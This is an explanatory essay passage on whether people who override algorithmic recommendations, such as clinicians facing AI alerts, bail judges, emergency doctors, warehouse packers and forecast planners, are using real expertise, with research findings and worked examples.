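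Other parts of the scale are stricter. Any antibiotic without an indication "based on documented findings" can score 1, so a sound prescription can fail because the clinician saw the reason but didn't write it down. On the scale for tests, ordering an unjustified blood count for a simple cold scores 3 and passes, but leaving out a rapid throat test for tonsillitis scores 2 and fails. This counts as an error even if the clinician correctly judged that the patient didn't need the throat test. The paper's figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. Some of those errors were probably defensible decisions, but nobody has counted how many.

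Comparing two groups doesn't remove this bias, because the tool and the graders apply similar standards. In an invented example, suppose 100 visits include 50 real treatment errors and 10 skilled deviations that graders also mark as errors. The tool persuades clinicians to correct four of the errors and abandon four of the skilled deviations. The graders then count 52 errors instead of 60, a 13% reduction. But 50 patients still get worse treatment than they could have, because 46 real errors remain and four patients lose the benefit of a skilled deviation.

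The study itself contains a hint of this problem. Korom and colleagues found that the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits, but 19% and 22% when two OpenAI models did. They suggest Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, as a possible reason, because clinicians with the tool had been revising their notes to satisfy a language model.

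Error rates varied with the colour of the software's response for treatment and diagnosis, but not for tests. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%, so more than half of the final red alerts concerned a diagnosis that the physicians accepted. However, these figures include clinicians who were not shown the alerts and so could not have disagreed with them. The 2025 study therefore did not examine justified disagreement.

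### What reviewers made of refused alerts

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged both the advice and the clinician's response. It rated 918 alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The paper reports how often clinicians followed the advice and how often the panel thought their decision was justified. The breakdown comes from matching the counts in the paper's flow diagram to those totals.

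| Clinician's response to the red alert | Cases | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow the advice | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |

If we take the result at face value, 92% of refusals were errors, which is strong evidence against treating every refusal as expertise. It still wouldn't justify letting the software correct the record by itself, because in the cost rule's first example, asking is better unless the chance of error is above 95%.

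Clinicians also showed no sign of refusing poor advice more often than good advice. The panel rated 8.2% of all the alerts as neutral or worse. If the panel considered a refusal justified only when the advice was poor, clinicians who refused at random would have been right about 8% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

However, the paper doesn't define "justified" or describe anyone asking the clinicians why they had refused. The clinicians may not have recorded some of their reasons, so 8% is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

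The middle row is harder to interpret because one alert can contain several recommendations. In an example from the 2025 study, the model flagged anaemia in a vomiting toddler and recommended that the clinician reconsider the diagnosis, consider iron studies and look into the child's diet. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final record shows no iron studies. That might be a lapse, or a sensible way to spare the family the cost of a test. A single judgement of the whole response can't show whether the clinician was right to follow or ignore each recommendation.

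### Training a system on its users' overrides

Penda adjusted the model's instructions in response to feedback but did not train the model on clinicians' refusals. Singh, Gupta and colleagues at Altitude, a company with a clinical AI platform for chronic disease, propose such training in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has made such a comparison.

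For each recommendation, the system would record the patient's state, the advice, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, and what they did instead. It would also record who the clinician was, how the organisation was paid, and what later happened to the patient. The proposal divides overrides into five kinds, and the system would learn something different from each.

| Kind of override | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What the system should revise |
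|---|---|---|
| Context | Has private information, such as a patient's admission that they skip their pills | Its description of the patient |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | Its estimate of the best action |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time or staff today | Nothing |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule, such as a specialist's sign-off | Its account of local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

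Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so software has to infer the kind. It would use what the clinician did instead, any reason they gave, their past overrides, and what colleagues did with similar advice to estimate a probability for each kind.

Capability overrides pose a particular danger. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that counts every refusal equally would conclude that the advice is bad and stop giving it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Their remedy is to weight each response by the clinician's estimated skill κ, a number from 0 to 1 for each clinical area:

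weight = β₀ + β₁κ

Here β₀ is the weight that everyone gets and β₁ is the extra weight for skill. Whether the remedy works depends on the ratio of β₁ to β₀. If the 35 clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9 (an invented figure), the 15 outweigh the 35 only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

A more serious problem is how the system estimates skill. It rates a clinician as skilled when the reward model predicts their choices well, then uses those ratings to retrain the reward model. A clinician who regularly notices something the model misses would be hard to predict, so the system would rate them as unskilled and give their overrides less weight. For this reason, it could have given low ratings to the neonatal nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them.

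Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the two estimates could converge on the clinicians' shared bias. They would therefore test the trained model on separate cases and reject it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse patient outcomes. But sicker patients may both prompt more overrides and have worse outcomes, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that an override was wrong. Also, once the system stops giving a piece of advice, clinicians can no longer override it, so new overrides can't show that dropping it was a mistake.

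Patient outcomes can provide little evidence about whether clinicians were right to refuse an alert. Treatment failed in about 2% of Penda's patients, so 232 refused alerts would yield about five failures, too few to distinguish good refusals from bad ones. Softer measures, such as whether patients seek care elsewhere, can mislead. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the medicine they wanted. Singh and colleagues favour chronic disease partly because clinicians see the same patients repeatedly and can check whether blood pressure or blood sugar has reached a target. Their paper presents a design that came from work on a single platform, but no trial. In April 2026 they said validation was under way and they would report it separately.

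## Judges and emergency doctors who overrule a prediction

The Kenyan trial had too few treatment failures to show whether clinicians were right to refuse an alert. Bail courts decide thousands of similar cases a year and record what released defendants do next, and large emergency departments keep comparable records. With that much data, researchers can check whether people who overrule a prediction know something it leaves out. In this section, a deviation is a decision that differs from what a statistical score recommends or predicts. It may rest on private information, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, or on nothing useful.

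### Bail scores and missing outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where software gives judges a risk report on each defendant. The software adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions, pending charges and probation. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, which is true in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins.

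Judges can override the recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 12% of the cases where the software recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention. The report also contains information that the scores ignore, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number, a detailed description of the charge, and sometimes a court officer's warning that the defendant threatens somebody. Most judges decide from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so researchers can read much of the information that judges have beyond the scores.

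It is still hard to tell whether an override was right. If a judge jails someone the software would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the data contain outcomes ("labels") only for the people judges selected for release.

Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 defendants share a score. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 offend, and jails the other 20. Under this assumption, 2 of the 20 would have offended. That's about right if she jailed people for no good reason. But if she noticed real threats not reflected in the score, perhaps 10 of the 20 would have offended, and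 researchers who relied on the assumption would miss the skill they were looking for. Angelova and colleagues calculate that without any assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

Judges may also have aims other than reducing risk. A sentencing judge considers punishment and deterrence, so a lenient sentence for a high-risk offender needn't mean the judge disagrees about the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem. It is smaller in bail cases, because the law in the city Angelova studied requires judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), and to consider nothing else.

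### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate among released defendants − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of them commit misconduct. If the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores and 14% of those committed misconduct, the judge's overrides would have raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points. This difference would be zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but wants to release more of them.

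The researchers have to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, because judges jailed some of the people it would have released. They rely on the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so judges see similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone below that score, as the algorithm would. They repeat this at different scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates.

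The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised defendants' misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% estimates in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

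The comparison with random release is the less reliable result. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and it relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean that judges jailed safer people than they released. But if the 14.7% estimate were two of its own standard errors higher, at 16.7%, the implied rate would be about 21%, and jailing these defendants would look much more sensible.

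The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was 91% when misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, and 95% when judges were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

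### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, sex, race and political party didn't predict performance. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But that group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did worse too.

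To see where the difference came from, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm uses. The two models produced nearly identical misconduct rates, which suggests that both groups treat those facts in much the same way. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their habits, as the clinicians in Goldberg's experiment did, whereas the better judges outperformed theirs. The better judges' departures from habit therefore seem to have reflected useful information.

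The risk reports give some idea of what that information was. Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release defendants who had no telephone or lived out of state, facts that don't predict misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by a court officer, both of which predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographics such as race.

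Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges cut their release rates by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely moved. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The extra caution had little effect on misconduct among those released.

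Some of the better judges' success may come from the conditions they set for release rather than from better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision, whereas the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them could get better results without being any better at choosing whom to release. The study measures the combined result of these conditions and the choice of whom to release, and can't fully separate their effects.

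Whether a judge overrides a recommendation can also depend on the personal consequences. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. The judges' private information is unlikely to have changed so briefly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it would be blamed less for a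 bad outcome. Following a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the judge agrees with the algorithm's risk assessment.

Results from other courts and algorithms are more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes. That is much lower than Angelova's 90%, but the two estimates measure somewhat different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, and found that its recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone.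 In the first field trial of that score, judges followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges without it.

### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

Screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

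Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They hadn't been told which scores were wrong, so they must have been relying on something else, such as the caller's account or the family's records.

This design largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because the researchers could identify a faulty score without knowing what later happened to the child. But it tests an easier task than the bail study did. A screener can notice that a score makes no sense for a family without being able to improve on a correctly calculated one. So the result supports letting people override a system that may malfunction, but it doesn't show whether their overrides help when the system works properly.

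### Swapping doctors' decisions between similar patients

Emergency doctors face a comparable choice when they decide whether to admit a patient with acute bleeding in the digestive tract or send them home. A standard risk score with nine inputs helps identify patients who can safely leave. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) asked in *Auditing for Human Expertise* whether doctors' decisions contain information about patients that those nine inputs do not.

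Comparing accuracy can't show whether a doctor uses information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a patient's true risk depends on a blood test and on how the patient looks. The algorithm uses only the blood test, but uses it precisely. The doctor uses both, but crudely, and is less consistent on a bad day. The doctor may then make more mistakes overall, even though only the doctor takes the patient's appearance into account.

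Alur and colleagues test for the information directly. Let X be the inputs to the score, Ŷ the doctor's decision, and Y whether the patient turned out to need hospital care. If doctors add nothing, then among patients with the same X, the decision is unrelated to the outcome:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The test works as follows:

1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
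3. For each pair, toss a coin and, on heads, swap the two decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and see how often the swapped data have as few errors as the real data.

If doctors have no information beyond what the score uses, swapping their decisions between two patients who look identical in that information should make no systematic difference. If swapping nearly always makes the decisions worse, the doctors were telling those patients apart.

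Suppose doctors see five pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient needs to be admitted and the other doesn't, and the doctors admit exactly one. The table shows how often randomly swapping the decisions within pairs would do at least as well as the doctors did.

| Pairs in which doctors admitted the right patient | Errors in the real data | Chance that a swapped version does at least as well |
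|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1 in 32 (3%) |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 6 in 32 (19%) |
| 3 of 5 | 4 | 16 in 32 (50%) |

Admitting the right patient in five out of five pairs would be fairly good evidence that doctors have private information, but four out of five could easily be luck. With more pairs, doctors can make more mistakes and still pass the test. If they admit the right patient in 15 of 20 pairs, random swapping would do at least as well only 2% of the time.

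Doctors can pass the test while being less accurate than the algorithm. If we add to those 20 pairs another 80 in which neither patient needed hospital care, the algorithm correctly sends all 160 of the added patients home. In the 20 mixed pairs, it has to treat both patients alike, so it gets one of each pair right, for a total of 180 of 200, or 90%. The doctors get 30 of the 40 patients in the mixed pairs right, but they needlessly admit one patient in 30 of the other 80 pairs, so their total is 160 of 200, or 80%. Those 30 mistakes don't affect the test, because swapping the decisions in a pair where neither patient needed care doesn't change the number of errors. The test therefore still detects that the doctors use information the algorithm lacks.

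Alur and colleagues found this pattern in records from a large academic hospital system. The risk score identified at-risk patients very well and was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions used information the score lacked. A hospital that automated the decision because the score had the better record would lose that information.

Perfect matches are rare in real data, which weakens the test. If one patient in a pair has a slightly worse blood result, a doctor may admit that patient because of a difference the score also has, and swapping will make the doctor look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues prove a bound on how often the test wrongly finds expertise. With a significance level α, L pairs and K rounds of swapping, the false-positive rate is at most

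α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε measures how imperfect the worst match is. It is zero if a doctor using only the recorded inputs would have been just as likely to swap the two decisions. With α = 5%, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 15% for 100 pairs and about 44% for 500. More pairs make it easier to detect real expertise, but weaken the guarantee against detecting it where there is none.

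The test also requires an outcome that the doctor's decision doesn't itself produce. If admitting a patient makes a treatment more likely, and researchers count that treatment as proof of need, decisions and outcomes will be correlated even if the doctor has no private information.

### Finding the cases where a person adds something

A hospital would also like to know which patients the doctors' information helps with. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace the matched pairs with larger groups of cases that look alike to a whole class of algorithms. A group S counts as indistinguishable if no model f in the class can predict much about the outcome within it:

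|Cov(f(X), Y | S)| ≤ α

where α is now a small tolerance. The covariance measures how far the prediction and the outcome rise and fall together. The method then checks whether the expert's judgment is related to the outcome inside each group. If it is, a simple regression for that group uses the judgment to improve the prediction. Otherwise, the regression gives the judgment no weight.

Using the expert's judgment reduces squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between that judgment and the outcome, give or take the tolerance. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and no model can tell which. A model can then do no better than predict 50% for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a doctor correctly identifies 70% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, the covariance between the doctor's judgment and the outcome is 0.10. Letting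 the model use that judgment therefore cuts the error by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, to 0.21.

In a test on chest X-rays, human readers did not outperform the algorithms on average. But their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a subset the method could identify in advance. It also helped a good deal when several models agreed. Agreement among models is a poor reason to dismiss a doctor who disagrees, since models trained on similar data can miss the same things.

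A positive result depends on which class of models the researchers choose. If they test only simple models, the expert may just be using a complicated pattern in the X-ray that a better model could learn. Only a test against very flexible models suggests that the expert is using facts missing from the X-ray. This distinction matters for deciding whether to collect new data or build a better model, but it hardly matters for deciding when to consult a person today, because the available software can't make the prediction in either case.

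### Why an intended action is evidence

A person's choice can reveal a hidden fact even if the person doesn't know the fact and the choice is bad. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines. Gamblers are drawn to one machine or the other depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has noticed this and sets the payouts to exploit it. All four combinations are equally common.

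| Situation | Machine the gambler is drawn to | Payout rate of machine 1 | Payout rate of machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights not blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. When an inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither the casino's records nor the inspector's experiment gives a reason to prefer one machine.

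A gambler can still do better without knowing that drink or lights have anything to do with it. She notices which machine she was about to play and plays the other one, which wins 45% of the time. Her intention carries information about the hidden situation that neither she nor the inspector has recorded. In symbols, if x is the action she intends, she should choose the action a that maximises

E(Y_a | intended action = x)

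where Y_a is the payout she would get from a.

A system that overrules people can use their intentions in the same way. A doctor's wish to admit a patient with a low risk score is evidence about that patient, and the best response may be to admit the patient, send them home, or do another test. A deviation can therefore be informative without being right, as in the casino, where the intended action is always wrong.

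To use this evidence, the system has to record the person's intended action before it shows a recommendation or blocks that action. Once a doctor has seen the score, their decision is partly a response to it and may be weaker evidence about the patient. The system also needs data on what happens when people act against their intentions, which is much easier to collect with slot machines than with patients who have internal bleeding.

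### Training a model to hand cases over

In learning to defer, developers train a model to decide which cases to predict itself and which to give to a person. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe the usual design. A classifier makes predictions, for instance whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and a second component, the rejector, decides for each X-ray whether to use the classifier's answer or ask the radiologist. If all errors are equally costly, the best rule is to hand over a case when

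P(the expert is right | x) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right | x)

where x is the information the model has. If the classifier is 70% sure of its answer and the radiologist gets 80% of similar images right, the radiologist should decide. At 60%, the classifier should. A hospital can also cap the share of cases it hands over, since radiologists' time is limited.

One reason to divide cases this way is that people rely too much on software when it gives them a wrong second opinion. Mozannar and colleagues train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the radiologist, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases where the radiologist is weak. They prove that this is hard even in the simple setting where both are linear. Even if some pair makes no errors, no efficient method can always find one that does much better than chance, unless a widely held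 assumption in computer science is false. The training data are also hard to collect, because each case needs both the expert's answer and the true one.

Learning to defer differs from deferring to a particular override because the rejector assigns the case before the person has said anything, using only the information available to the model. It can learn that radiologists often know more about certain kinds of patients, but it has no way to detect that this radiologist has just spoken to this patient. If it assigns the case to the classifier, the radiologist never gets a chance to mention the conversation.

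Most of these methods also assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert, takes into account the time and the expert's recent accuracy, so it can hand over fewer cases as the expert tires.

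They compared it with a standard rejector that ignores time. The first test used everyday photographs and simulated people whose accuracy changed in the same way as that of three real annotators.

| Test | Standard method | Method that tracks drift |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator with the largest gain | 90.4% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Photographs, annotator with the smallest gain | 93.9% correct | 94.8% correct |
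| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Offensive tweets, steadily tiring expert | 90.7% correct | 92.1% correct |

The X-ray figures measure how well the system separates patients with a finding from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replayed the three annotators' actual answers to the photographs, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance. The X-ray test used a simulated radiologist, which Mou and colleagues based on a study of fatigue. They exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen in real hospitals.

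Most of the improvement on photographs came from learning the usual pattern of tiredness. Withholding all feedback about whether the expert had recently been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when a person's accuracy fell in a way that wasn't in the model's training data, but even then it added at most 0.58 points.

The feedback has a gap similar to the one in the bail data, because the system can check an expert's answers only on the cases it hands over. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops consulting her, it gets no data showing that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

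### Track records and the decision at hand

All these methods give averages over past cases. The swapping test can show that emergency doctors as a group have useful information, but it can't show whether the doctor who has just admitted a low-risk patient is using it or misread the chart. At most, a record supplies a rough value for p in the cost rule, the chance that a deviation is an error. If doctors who departed from the score for a certain kind of patient were right 70% of the time, p for the next such departure is about 30%, well inside the range where the rule's first example favours asking. At those costs, only an extremely good or extremely bad record would justify anything else.

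Records of individuals are less reliable than records of groups. Judges in the bail study performed somewhat consistently over time, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after adjustment for statistical noise. But Angelova and colleagues warn that the estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs, even though the average judge in the sample had about 600 cases. If a hospital rated its doctors on a few dozen overrides each, the ratings would mostly reflect chance.

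Organisations can use what they learn without ranking anyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the relevant facts that the better judges use, teaching other judges to consider them, and giving judges regular feedback about the defendants they released. Adding facts to the algorithm is one way to learn from repeated deviations, which warehouses and shops have also tried.

Mou and colleagues warn that the same records of an expert's correct and incorrect answers could be used to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only to decide who handles a case. Their results suggest that a system might often manage without live monitoring, since the general pattern of fatigue provided most of the benefit, but they still needed data on each annotator's accuracy to train the system.

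Monitoring could also distort the evidence. Judges were more likely to follow recommendations to detain when they were about to face voters, and a doctor who expects a manager to review every override has a similar reason to follow the score. The doctor might then discharge a patient who looked unwell, and the hospital would record the case as one where the doctor and the algorithm agreed.

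## Packers, store managers and delivery drivers who depart from the computed plan

In logistics, a deviation is a departure from a computed plan, such as a box size, a stock order, a sales forecast or a delivery route. People make the same few departures repeatedly, so companies can measure the time, stock or sales lost to each one. A doctor's override, by contrast, concerns one patient, and the result may never be recorded.

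Repetition also makes asking cheaper, because a company pays to investigate a recurring pattern only once. A $100,000 investigation of a pattern that recurs a million times costs 10 cents per occurrence, and nobody has to stop work to answer a prompt.

### Packers who take a larger box

At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software prescribes which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. They distinguish information deviations, in which the packer has information the software lacks and a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the packer dislikes the prescribed arrangement, can't manage it, or chooses not to follow it exactly.

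Whether a packer switches to a smaller or a larger box helps distinguish expertise from error. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), the software did not account for items that fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box than it prescribed. Closing the smaller box shows that the software overestimated the space needed, though not that the contents will arrive undamaged. A switch to a larger box shows much less, because the packer may have found the tight arrangement too difficult or wanted an easier job. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples of what leads packers to depart from the plan.

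Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which orders packers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the software to prescribe a larger box for those orders. They then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

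The prediction was useful but far from precise. With the old software, packers used the prescribed box size or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages, so many of the orders that got a larger box didn't need it. Miller reports that Alibaba may spend more on boxes but saves more through fewer packing delays, and that the change could save it over $2.6 million a year.

The time saved is surprisingly large for the number of switches prevented. In every 100 targeted packages, the new software prevented about six switches and saved the time needed to pack four and a half packages. If the whole saving came from those six, preventing each one must have saved nearly four-fifths of the usual packing time. That's possible if packers who switch have already filled the small box and must start again. But some of the saving may have come from packers who would have struggled on with the small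 box. They would have been following the instructions, so a record of deviations would not have shown that the plan was slowing them down.

The experiment tested a new plan rather than the packers' judgment, so it can't show whether any particular switch was wise. Alibaba could still benefit from the switches because they showed where the old plan was hard to carry out. The company could make the plan easier to follow whether the packers were skilled, tired or unwilling.

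### Store managers who order early

Supermarket managers often change the orders that replenishment software recommends. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores of one chain. Managers consistently brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. How much they did this depended on product characteristics such as case size relative to average sales, available shelf space and uncertainty of demand.

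The researchers concluded that managers were considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping products in stock, both of which the software ignored. In an invented example, moving a case from Saturday to Thursday adds 4 cents to the cost of holding stock but saves 30 cents in labour, because staff are busy on Saturday. Software that counts only the stock cost treats the change as a loss of 4 cents, although it saves 26 cents once labour is included.

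These results suggest a way to test whether a deviation reflects knowledge without asking anyone to explain what they know. If a deviation recurs in the same direction, it probably isn't random noise. If it grows or shrinks with facts that affect the right answer, such as the size of a case, the person is probably responding to those facts. And if it also improves the result once all the relevant costs are included, the company has good reason to change its plan.

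Van Donselaar and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that managers may depart from the software because their own incentives differ from its aim of minimising cost. A manager who wants a calmer Saturday would also order early, especially for bulky products that take a long time to unpack. So a link between case size and early ordering doesn't show, on its own, whether managers are trying to reduce the company's costs or make their own day easier.

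The two motives largely coincide for handling costs, since less work at peak times can benefit both the manager and the chain. They would conflict if, say, a manager earned a bonus on sales while head office paid for the unsold stock. The manager would then have a reason to over-order every week, especially products with uncertain demand. This deviation would be consistent and vary with the product, and it would even look profitable if the company measured only the store's sales. The profit test therefore has to include costs that fall on other people.

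The researchers also built a rule from the managers' behaviour and used it to adjust the software's orders. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average days of inventory. As with Goldberg's models of clinicians, the managers' knowledge seems to have been in their usual response to a product, while some of their departures from it were noise.

Other researchers have interpreted similar behaviour less favourably. According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), which reports a field experiment, store managers constantly postponed orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The study attributes this to behavioural biases. An early order would look the same in either study's order log, so researchers can't distinguish bias from knowledge by the dates alone. They also need to know whether the timing follows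 the features of the product and how the change affects total costs.

### Planners who raise or lower a sales forecast

Companies that make or sell thousands of products usually let software forecast next month's sales from past sales. A committee of forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff then reviews the forecasts for important products and changes some because of a coming promotion, the weather or news from a customer. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Increases were much less likely to help than decreases.

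An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the details. One company made medicines, one made food, one made household products, and the fourth was a retailer. An adjustment was in the right direction if, for example, a planner raised the forecast and sales then exceeded the software's figure. A "small" adjustment was below the median size for adjustments in the same direction at that company.

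| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues use the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. A planner who knows about a large promotion will make a large change, while one who has heard a vague rumour will make a small one. If that's right, the size of a deviation is a clue to the evidence behind it, and a system can record it without having to ask the planner. The retailer's small increases, though, helped less than half the time.

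An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse. If the software predicts 100 sales, the planner raises this to 160 and the shop sells 120, the error grows from 20 to 40. At the retailer, 51% of increases were in the wrong direction and another 32% went too far. The median error rose from 21% to 43% on forecasts that planners raised, and fell from 25% to 21% on those they lowered.

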